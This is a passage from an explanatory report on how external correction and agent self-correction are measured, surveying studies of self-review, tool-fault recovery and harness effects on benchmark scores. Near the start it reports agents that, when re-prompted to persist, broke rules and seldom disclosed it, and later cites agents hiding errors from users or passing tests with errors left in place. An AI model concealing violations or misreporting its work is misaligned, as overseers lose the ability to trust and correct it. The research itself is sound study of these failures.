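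In the marker-only control runs, the harness sent a stopped agent only the line identifying the message as automatic, with no instruction to continue. In 23 of the 24 combinations, violations didn't differ significantly from those in the runs without persistence. The exception was gpt-oss-120b with rules in documents, where violations rose by 12.4 percentage points, but one such result among 24 comparisons could easily be chance. The extra turn alone evidently did little, so most of the re-prompts' effect probably came from the instruction to keep going. The judge model identified only 4 of 91 violations in which agents had mistaken the re-prompt for the user's permission.

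These results come from one harness and open models, none of which were specially trained to persist through long runs. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a harness can make an agent look more persistent while making it behave worse. A scorer that checked only finished work would have counted many of these violations as recoveries.

In the judged sample, the six models with the most violations disclosed them in only 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 runs each. A person who relied on the agents' own reports to decide when to step in would have missed most of the violations.

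### Counting interventions

The most obvious way to measure external correction is to count how often someone steps in. For example, rules that California introduced in 2014 required companies testing driverless cars to report each "disengagement", an occasion when the self-driving system failed or the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Newspapers then ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

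Google's report for the fourteen months to November 2015 shows how much judgement goes into such a figure. Google reported 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. In 69 of them, the driver took over for safety. Google replayed those 69 in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13. The figure would have been very different if the company had counted only those 13, or every time a driver switched the system off for any reason.

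The ranking had other weaknesses. Companies drove in different places, and a mile on an empty motorway is easier than a mile in central San Francisco. A cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. A company that wants a good figure also has a reason to test on easy roads or discourage its drivers from intervening, even though safety requires the opposite.

The count also misses help from people who don't take over the driving. When a driverless taxi is uncertain how to pass a blocked lane, it can request help from a remote worker, who suggests a route while the car keeps driving itself. By the four questions, the car detects the problem and carries out the remedy, but the human helps choose it, even though no disengagement occurs.

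Regulators have partly moved away from disengagement reports. In 2025, California proposed replacing them with reports of events such as system failures and cars that become stuck in traffic. The federal road safety agency has required reports of certain crashes since 2021. These measure harm more directly but don't show how often a human prevented it.

The interventions an agent needs are even easier to undercount, because its owner usually isn't watching. Suppose one agent makes ten serious mistakes in a month and the owner notices three, while another makes four and she notices all of them. If she corrects every mistake she notices, the first agent receives three interventions and the second receives four, so the worse agent looks more independent.

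A count of zero also doesn't show that the mistake rate is zero. If an observer would have caught every mistake and there were none in $n$ independent steps, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a mistake per step is about $3/n$. For the shop's 1,200 steps, that is 0.25%, or an average of three mistakes a month. If the owner checked only 100 steps, chosen at random, and found no mistakes, the limit is 3%, or 36 mistakes a month.

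For the count to be useful, a tester would have to decide beforehand what requires an intervention, record how much of the work someone checked, and note the answers to the four questions for each intervention. It would also help to copy the shop's state just before each intervention and let the copy run without help, as Google did with its simulations. Some copies would recover, and in those cases the intervention came before the agent had a chance to correct its own mistake.

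## Self-correction and how it is tested

If nobody intervenes, an agent has to correct its own mistakes. Suppose the tea shop's agent has ordered 400 tins instead of 40. It first has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps from the bank balance. It then has to trace the problem to an order it placed two days earlier and cancel that order without disturbing the others. It should also report the mistake to the owner, because her money may be tied up until the supplier refunds it.

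A test has to score each of these steps separately, because an agent can manage some and fail at others. It might notice the low balance but blame the bank, or cancel the order and never mention it. It can also repair an error without noticing it, for example if it routinely returns surplus stock at the end of the month.

### Early studies that stopped at the right answer

The first studies of self-correction in language models used a simple test in which a model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again. Researchers call this *intrinsic* self-correction if the model gets no new outside information before answering again.

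Several studies in 2023 reported large gains from having models review their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The tester ended the revision once an answer was right, so the model could not then change it to a wrong one.

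Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a review changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones and 10% of its wrong answers to right ones. If the model reviews everything, its accuracy falls to $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1$, or 58%. If the tester lets it review only its wrong answers, its accuracy rises to $0.6+0.4\times0.1$, or 64%. The model treats its wrong answers the same way in both cases, so the gain comes from the tester identifying which answers were wrong.

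More generally, let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $f$ the share of right answers that a review spoils, and $g$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Accuracy after the review is

$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)g$$

which is higher than $a$ only if $g/f > a/(1-a)$. At 60% accuracy, the model has to fix wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95.5%, it needs more than 21 times. Better models therefore have to be much more selective about what they change.

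Huang and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments with and without the correct answers, allowing up to two rounds of revision:

| Model and test | First answer | Tester stops at right answers | Model decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

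GPT-3.5's gain on the common sense test was the largest, but it required hardly any ability to correct errors. Each question has five options, so if GPT-3.5 had guessed among the untried ones whenever the tester rejected an answer, it would have corrected half of its initial errors in two rounds and scored 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues found other unfair advantages. In one writing task, the review prompt contained requirements that the original prompt had left out. When they added these to the original prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. They also compared methods using the same number of answers. On school maths, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with nine answers, while a majority vote over nine answers scored 88.2%.

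In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field and called tests that use the correct answers unrealistic. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves on general tasks. Prompting alone did work on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the answer splits into parts that the model can check separately. Reliable outside feedback and large-scale training also helped. They found that models were weakest at producing the feedback, which corresponds to noticing and locating the error.

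They also proposed that, for a fair test, the first attempt should use all the information that could have improved it. A model that can search the web only during its review has an unfair advantage, because it could have searched before answering. Running code during the review is fair, because the model can't run a program it hasn't written yet. By the same reasoning, a test may stop once the agent succeeds if the agent would also find out in real use whether it had succeeded, for example from a supplier that rejects bad orders.

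### When a second look helps

Newer models are better at self-correction, though not in every case. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their own answers without outside help. With results pooled across the models, these reviews significantly improved scores on every benchmark.

The largest gains were on logic puzzles in which the model has to set each of several variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Checking a solution is easy, even though finding one can be very hard. On average, a review removed about two-thirds of the errors.

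Stav and colleagues report spoiled and fixed answers as shares of all questions. Dividing them by the number of answers that were right or wrong at first gives $f$ and $g$, and a more mixed picture:

| Model and test | Right at first | Right answers spoiled ($f$) | Wrong answers fixed ($g$) | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, logic puzzles | 34.6% | 6% | 50% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 0% | 73% | 93.6% |
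| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert-level exam | 13.5% | 63% | 17% | 20.0% |

On the logic puzzles, the models could evidently tell good answers from bad ones. DeepSeek's gain on the exam was also statistically significant, but the model changed nearly two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose because few of its original answers were right. The review seems to have worked more like a fresh attempt than a correction. Stav and colleagues didn't compare it with a majority vote using the same amount of compute.

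In one varied set of reasoning tasks, reviews helped more on tasks that judge models rated as easy to verify (a correlation of 0.65) or as requiring much reasoning (0.54). Reviews could hurt performance on tasks with no clear right answer. In Codenames, a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Results from slightly older models were uneven too. Tie, Yuan and colleagues compared several correction methods on seven sets of questions in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025). One intrinsic method, Self-Refine, raised the average score on the science questions of GPQA from 18.6% to 40.7%. But these questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The lower starting score suggests that the models could have done better on their first attempts, which makes this the kind of unfair comparison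 that Kamoi and colleagues had warned about. Another method, Reflexion without its usual tools, lowered the average score on common sense by 16 points. DeepSeek-V3 gained little from extra reviews, which Tie and colleagues attribute to the correction already built into its reasoning.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests this built-in correction directly by planting a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, in the opening lines of a model's solution and letting the model continue. On school maths, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%, while Gemma 2 27B's fell from 90.8% to 12.1%.

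Results also depended on which model had written the opening. QwQ 32B, an early reasoning model, reached 66.4% when it continued its own text but only 24.0% when it continued another model's. A third model had planted the mistakes in both cases, so the difference came from the surrounding text. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's tendency to check itself depended on its usual writing style. Most other models showed no such gap. Planted mistakes may also be easier for a model to spot than its own, because they are less like what it would write.

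### Faults with and without an error message

An agent can often learn more about its mistakes than these models could, because its tools return results. In October 2026, Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested what agents do when those results go wrong. The 24 tasks involved simulated services such as travel booking, share trading and a file system. Software between the agent and its tools introduced at most one fault per run:

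- a timeout
- a missing tool
- a renamed parameter
- a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%

Of the faults, only the wrong value came without an error message. Six models ran 1,920 trials, including some with no fault. A judge model then read one tool result and the agent's reaction to it, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

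Agents noticed the fault in 91.3% of cases with an error message and 58.8% of cases with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked properly, which makes the 58.8% less impressive. A noticing rate means little without this false-alarm rate, because an agent that reported a problem every time would score 100%.

If agents would have raised these false alarms regardless of the fault, we can subtract them. The wrong value then prompted a reaction in $(0.588-0.268)/(1-0.268)$, or about 44%, of the remaining cases, compared with 88% for error messages. So error messages were about twice as likely to prompt a reaction, up from 1.6 times as likely in the raw figures. This correction is rough because some complaints in trials without a fault may have been justified, and an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing.

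Recovery rates also need a baseline, because models' behaviour varies even between fault-free runs. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in exactly the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Agents recovered from 59.6% of timeouts, 59.2% of renamed parameters, 60.4% of wrong values and 39.9% of missing tools, so only missing tools clearly did harm.

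The result for wrong values can overstate recovery, because the measure covers only the state of the environment. If a false stock figure leads the tea shop's agent to tell the owner that she has 60 tins when she has 40, the database is still correct and the run counts as recovered.

The renamed parameter closely resembles the supplier's renamed field, but it was easier to handle. Each fault occurred only once, so an agent could recover by resending the same request, which wouldn't work in the shop.

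Agents recovered about as often when they noticed a problem (55.6% of trials) as when they didn't (55.7%). This comparison mixes easy and hard faults. Among faults of the same type, noticing was associated with better recovery, but the association weakened and was no longer statistically significant when Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same developer. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but didn't recover more often. Telling models to check every tool result, which was tried with only one pair, did not change how often they noticed faults. These findings come from only three pairs of models, all now old, and may not apply to reasoning models in general.

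### Natural errors with four levels of help

An agent's own mistakes differ from faults in its tools. If the agent orders the wrong tea, for example, the supplier will confirm the order as usual. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected such mistakes from agents' ordinary work. Ten open models attempted 487 tasks in customer service, tool use and everyday apps. The researchers selected 129 errors from these runs and saved the agent's history and the state of the environment just after each one. Twelve models then continued from these points with four levels of help, which gave 5,760 continuations.

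| Help | What the agent received | Runs that corrected the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | The ordinary history | 28 of 1,437 |
| Notice | A message that an earlier action was an error | 33 of 1,437 |
| Location | Which action it was | 33 of 1,437 |
| Repair guidance | What the action changed, a tested way to undo it where one existed, and when to involve the user | 151 of 1,437 |

Each level adds one piece of information while the error and the starting state stay the same. With the notice, the agent no longer has to detect the error. With the location, it no longer has to find where the error is, and with the guidance, it already has most of the repair plan. It still has to carry out the plan and finish the task.

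For most models, only the guidance made a difference. They may still have failed to notice their errors, because an agent that can't work out a repair will do no better for knowing that it needs one. A weakness late in the process can therefore hide an earlier one. In the customer-service tasks without guidance, 11 of the 12 models told the user about the error in at most 6% of runs, even when a notice had just pointed it out to the model.

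GPT-6.1 Sol was the exception. Its correction rate in customer service rose with each level of help, from 24% without any to 29%, 37% and 42%. But these rates are based on only 38 errors, so each increase represents two or three more corrected runs.

Dokme and colleagues call a recovery complete if the agent corrects the error and finishes the task without damaging anything else. In customer service, the agent must also meet the user's request, follow the rules, make no false claims and tell the user about the error. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest rate of complete recovery, 16% unaided and 27% with guidance. Llama 3.3 70B corrected ten customer-service errors with guidance but made no complete recoveries, because it never met the user's request.

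These rates can't reach 100% because the researchers proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix. They found a working fix for 57 and couldn't determine whether the other 57 were fixable. With guidance, the best model completed 54% of recoveries from customer-service and tool-use errors that had a known fix. Of all 57 errors with a known fix, 12 were never corrected by any model.

Agents didn't always fix the errors they reported. With guidance, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of its customer-service runs but corrected the error in none of them. In the tool-use tasks, agents corrected the error in 84 guided runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

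All the errors came from open models, so GPT-6.1 Sol and most of the other models were always continuing another model's work. Giving every model the same errors makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how often each model would correct its own errors. A strong model might find a weaker model's mistake obvious because it would never have made it. It might also do worse when continuing an unfamiliar history, as QwQ did in the maths test and as several models did when they took over GPT-4o mini's investments.

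### Successful runs with the error still in place

A test that scores only the finished task would have missed many uncorrected errors. Among the everyday-app tasks in *SecondChance*, 84 continuations passed the task's own test, but 40 of these left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. The tea shop's agent could likewise pay a supplier twice and still pass a test that checks only whether the right tea is on the shelves.

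Even a check aimed at the repair can miss a mistake. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues studied programs that needed repair after an update to the software they depended on. Many wrong repairs ran without an error message. Checks on typical inputs accepted 41% of the possible wrong repairs in the main test. Adding one unusual input, written from the notes describing the update, reduced this to 6.5%.

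When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing among prepared pieces of code, the extra input helped the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, less. The share of its wrong programs that passed fell from 71% to 48%, though it produced few wrong programs. In the tea shop, an agent might replace "quantity: 40" with "units: 40" and get a confirmation from the supplier. If a unit meant a case of twelve tins, the order would be for 480 tins. A scorer that treats the confirmation as proof of recovery would count the agent's second mistake as a success.

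### Why recovery rates differ between benchmarks

Recovery rates in other recent benchmarks range from a few percent to more than half. The benchmarks differ in who made the error, what the agent is told and what counts as recovery.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, ReInBench, from 1,259 records of agents using computers and websites. Nobody planted errors or interrupted the agents, which recovered from 725 of their 1,403 errors (52%), typically within two or three steps. In 172 of these recoveries, the agent showed no sign of having recognised the error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason, then choose the right product. The harness may also have contributed to some of the recoveries, because the count includes its built-in retries.

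In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six agents resume their own failed runs on long computer tasks. Each agent started 0 to 25 steps after the decisive error, with its earlier history but no warning that it had made a mistake. No agent, from any starting point, recognised the error more than 44.0% of the time or completed more than 25.5% of tasks, even with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5, which had the highest completion rate, completed 85.0% of the ordinary tasks that the researchers had used to build the longer ones.

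Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested a fault in which a tool carries out an action but its confirmation gets lost. The agent receives an error message although the action succeeded. If the tea shop's agent responds by placing the order again, it gets 80 tins instead of 40. Each run had a matching run without the fault, so the researchers could restrict the recovery rate to tasks the agent could otherwise do. With $C_i=1$ if the agent succeeded without the fault and $F_i=1$ if it succeeded with it, that rate is

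$$\frac{\sum_i C_iF_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

The agents succeeded in 83.5% of runs without the fault. In 46.7% of those cases, they also succeeded with it.

| Benchmark | Whose error? | What is the agent told? | What counts as recovery? | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Its own | Nothing | It resolves that one error | 52% |
| Hu and colleagues | Its own, from a failed run | Nothing | It completes the whole task in at least one of three attempts | At most 25.5% |
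| Dokme and colleagues | Usually another model's | Nothing, or up to three kinds of help | It fixes the error, does no other damage and completes the task, with further conditions where there is a user | At most 16% unaided |
| Sah and colleagues | Nobody's, since the tester drops a confirmation | A misleading error message | It completes the task with no missing or duplicate actions | 46.7% |

Both benchmarks use agents' own errors and give no warning, but the researchers chose the errors differently, which probably explains most of the gap between 52% and 25.5%. Duan and colleagues counted every error they could identify, including a click in the wrong field that the agent corrected moments later. Hu and colleagues used only failed runs and defined the decisive error as one that the agent hadn't undone, which excludes errors that an agent quickly repairs. Their tasks were also longer, and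 the errors in their failed runs typically took 17 steps to become apparent.

The researchers also differed in what they counted as success. In Duan's data, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some, which was no better than the 20.6% they completed when they recovered from none. The task completion rate can therefore be much lower than a local recovery rate of 52%.

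The two studies also measure the role of noticing errors differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how much it matters. In Duan's data, the agent had visibly recognised the error in 553 of the 725 recoveries. That share can be high even if agents usually fail after recognising an error. Hu and colleagues compared success rates with and without recognition. Averaged over the six agents, agents passed 15.6% of runs in which they recognised the error and 12.2% of runs in which they didn't.

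Hu and colleagues found some signs that errors become easier to notice but harder to repair as more steps pass. From 20 to 25 steps after the error, GPT-5.5's recognition rate rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, while its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. They suggest that the damage becomes more visible just as the screenshot showing its cause drops out of the context. However, the later test points contained fewer cases because some runs had already ended, so the sets of errors being compared weren't quite the same.

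There is better evidence that training can improve recovery. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on about 8,600 examples in which an agent finished a task despite an earlier error. The model's average recognition rate on new tasks rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, compared with 23.6% after training on a matching amount of successful work without such errors. Complete recovery remained rare, at 4.7% immediately after the error and zero from 20 steps onwards.

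An agent may also learn from fixing an error earlier in the same run. In Duan's data, after an agent recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but 47.5% of those of other types. Learning could explain the difference, but a type of error that the agent has already fixed once is also likely to be one it can fix easily.

Kraishan's findings on failed calls appear to differ from those of Sah and colleagues. Timeouts hardly affected the final state in Kraishan's test, whereas a lost confirmation led to many failures in UndoBench. The timing of the fault explains much of the difference. In a further experiment with two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, Sah and colleagues moved the fault to before the action took effect. With a simple rule that resent any failed call up to three times, the recovery rate was 78.4%, and there were no duplicates on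 tasks the agents could otherwise do. When the fault came after the action, the recovery rate with the same rule was 21.5%. The agent gets an error in both cases, but resending the call is a mistake if the action has already taken effect.

The rule for resending calls was preset, so UndoBench partly measures the software around the model. When the researchers made every service recognise and ignore repeated requests, the recovery rate after a lost confirmation rose to 97.2% with the same models.

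## Separating the model's contribution from the harness's

In UndoBench, recovery improved without any change to the models. Yet when people read that an agent ran a business for months with no human help, many conclude that its model can keep itself on course. That conclusion needs three premises:

- the model made the decisions that the test claims to measure
- the scorer checked the work itself, not only the agent's account of it
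- the model's choices could have changed the result

The absence of human help establishes none of these, because a harness can also retry, remind and check.

### A benchmark that a script could pass

All three premises failed in ComtradeBench, a benchmark that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) built and then audited in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. An agent downloads trade records page by page from a simulated service that sometimes returns errors, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals. The agent has to retry failed requests, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned records with a description and a log.

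On the original leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100. A script with no language model scored 96.8.

The harness handled nearly every step. It retried failed requests, went through the pages, cleaned the records and submitted them, while the model supplied a few values, such as which query to run. On one task, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B got identical scores in every matched run.

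The scorer also never compared the agent's records with the correct ones. It gave points for the right format, for a log that mentioned retries, and for a record count that matched the agent's own description. Invented records with a suitable format, log and description scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct records, and an empty file scored 0.648.

### Which decisions the model makes

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues write a score as $S(m,c,j)$, where $m$ is the model, $c$ the harness and $j$ the scorer. A leaderboard uses the same harness $c_0$ and scorer $j_0$ for every model, and its readers usually treat $S(m,c_0,j_0)$ as a property of $m$.

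They state two propositions about when this is justified. Suppose the harness makes every decision that matters and the scorer checks only the form of the work and the agent's account of it. Any two models that fill in the blanks equally well then get the same score:

$$S(m_1,c_0,j_0)=S(m_2,c_0,j_0)$$

No analysis of the leaderboard can then recover a difference between the models.

Conversely, suppose the model makes all these decisions and better work always gets a higher score. If two models then face the same simulated faults and score differently, the difference must come from their behaviour. Both propositions are close to being true by definition, but they lead to a condition that testers can check:

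$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

$D_{\text{claimed}}$ is the set of decisions that the tester claims to measure, and $D_{\text{model}}$ is the set that the harness leaves to the model. In a test with the supplier's renamed field, the tester claims to measure whether the model looks up the new name. If the harness fetches the current order form after every rejection, the model never makes that decision, so it is in $D_{\text{claimed}}$ but not in $D_{\text{model}}$. The tester can either change the harness so that the model makes the decision or describe the score as a result for the whole system.

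The audit compared three levels of harness:

| Level | What the harness does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries, goes through pages, cleans the records and submits them | Fills in a few blanks |
| L1 | Goes through pages and writes the final file | Decides whether to retry or skip after a fault |
| L2 | Passes on the model's tool calls | Everything else, including writing out the cleaned records |

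### Changing the harness and the scorer together

The tie disappeared at L2, with a new scorer that compared the records with the correct ones. Across five tasks with ten runs each, the average scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama and Qwen.

To find out whether one change would have been enough, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tried every combination with seven models on the task with duplicate records. Four of the models show the pattern:

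| Model | L0, old scorer | L2, old scorer | L0, new scorer | L2, new scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 0.523 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Changing only the scorer gave every model a perfect score, because the harness had done the work perfectly. Changing only the harness exposed differences between the models, but the old scorer distorted them. It gave GPT-5 0.768 for perfect records and Llama 0.523 for submissions that contained nothing correct.

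The L2 harness also revealed a difference in self-correction. GPT-4o began every run of this task by requesting page 0, although the pages started at 1. In 14 of 30 runs it eventually tried another page number, and it solved the task each time. In the other 16 it repeated the same request four to nine times and then submitted no data. The error message contributed to these failures by wrongly marking the request as worth retrying. At L0 the harness handled the pages, so this weakness couldn't affect GPT-4o's score.

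This is one team's audit of its own benchmark, and the original version had unusually obvious faults. The team probably didn't design its harness, scorer and leaderboard to fail, because it had settled on them before it suspected the problem. But it has tried the complete repair only on this benchmark.

The paper's checks of other benchmarks were more limited. The *τ-bench* scorer correctly failed recorded runs after the researchers inserted a wrong database entry or a wrong answer, so not every benchmark has a bad scorer. Switching between the four harnesses that come with *τ-bench* changed one model's average reward by as much as 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. This was with one run per task, and the researchers note that chance variation was about as large.

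### Choices that can't change the result

A model can make a decision without the test measuring anything. At L1, the model's only decision was whether to retry or skip after a fault, and in 120 runs no model ever skipped. Let $A$ be the model's action and $Y$ the result. For a test to detect the effect of the decision, models have to choose differently at least sometimes, and the choice has to matter:

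$$\mathrm{Var}(A)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a_1]\neq\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a_2]$$

for at least one pair of actions. More runs don't help if either condition fails.

A further experiment limited how many requests an agent could make to retrieve five pages of records and, in half the runs, reduced the limit partway through. If the reduction left no spare requests, each fault meant one lost page whether the agent retried or skipped. With four spare requests, the agent had room to retry, and the reduction hardly mattered. The agent's decisions could make a difference only when the number of spare requests was between these extremes. With no spare requests, a simple script that always retried lost more from the reduction than any of the three models did, so the models' losses weren't evidence of poor judgement.

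The tea shop can have the same problem. If the agent already has enough green tea for the month, its response to the renamed field can't affect sales. If the supplier has gone out of business, no response to the error will produce a delivery. A test of recovery needs a case in which only a good response works.

### Why no single split exists

Even when all three premises hold, we can't always say how much of a score belongs to the model. Take two invented models, A and B, with a thin harness that only passes on their actions and a thick one that also retries, reminds and checks:

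| | Thin harness | Thick harness | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 80 | +60 |
| Model B | 60 | 84 | +24 |
| B's lead | 40 | 4 | |

The thick harness adds 60 points for A and 24 for B. The *interaction* is the difference between these two effects:

$$(84-60)-(80-20)=-36$$

If the harness added the same amount to both models, we could easily divide the credit between the model and the harness. But B may already do some of what the thick harness does, such as checking its own orders. B also has less room to improve.

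Suppose the shop's owner replaces A in the thin harness with B in the thick one, and the score rises by 64 points. If she changes the harness first, it adds 60 points and the model adds 4. In the other order, the model adds 40 and the harness adds 24. Both accounts are correct. Averaging them credits the harness with 42 points and the model with 22, but this is only a convention, and it hides how much the effect of each change depends on the other.

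Shares of variance also depend on which combinations of model and harness the tester chose. Across the four scores, the model accounts for 19% of the variance, the harness for 69% and their interaction for 13%, with rounding. If the thin harness is replaced with a medium one, in which A scores 70 and B scores 80, the model and harness account for 46% each, although neither model has changed.

Each difference between two cells is still a fact. For example, the owner would lose 24 points by moving B from the thick harness to the thin one.

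Real models can differ even more sharply in which harness suits them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used 39 tasks that require an agent to reproduce a result from published research code. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of them in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 51.3% in a harness called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

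The harness also changed how the models worked. GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a chart in 56% of CORE-Agent runs but only 1% of Codex runs. Reading the chart often failed when the agent had given up on running the original code. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the same share of tasks, 82.1%, in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, an open-source harness, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and harness are "not cleanly separable".

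### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all developers and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features built by the model's developer. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

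GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. They came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap was large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

This interaction is much like the one between A and B. Reasoning effort changed scores a lot in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, where scores had little room to rise. According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, each score comes from a single run, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance, but the gaps between the columns are far too large to be explained that way.

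The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum reasoning effort, the test cost ARC Prize $17,332 with the Provider Adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness. Across the games that both harnesses solved at the same reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total.

News reports often compared scores across the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

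In July, OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

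OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings on the score. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that preserved reasoning isn't the whole explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, but the Provider Adapter still added 61.5 points.

### Whether preserved reasoning counts as help

OpenAI argues that the official harness handicapped its model, because the company trains and deploys its models with both settings on. The human players who set the benchmark's baseline could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

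A harness that preserves the model's reasoning only returns what the model wrote. This isn't external correction in the sense used so far, because the harness doesn't detect a mistake or choose a remedy. A harness that fetches the supplier's new order form, by contrast, adds information the model never requested.

But the Standard harness also tests whether a model can decide what to keep in its notes. ARC Prize explains that the harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves that decision to the model. An agent that runs a shop for a month needs this skill because its full history won't fit into its context. The shared interface also allows comparisons between developers' models. People can read the notes but not the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so it is harder to find out why an agent using that adapter stayed coherent.

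The Provider Adapter's score of 99.9% is the better evidence of how GPT-6 Astra behaves as OpenAI deploys it, and a tester who deletes the model's reasoning is interfering with it. That score isn't enough to show that the model stays coherent in every reasonable harness, because the same model scored 62.7% in a different one.

### Benchmarks where the harness mattered little

Other experiments found much smaller effects. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks:

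| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The first harness offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing, and had no such limit. Only Inkling's results changed much between harnesses. The harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, the model 2.7%, the interaction between them 0.4% and the task 32%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation between runs.

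The harness had a greater effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

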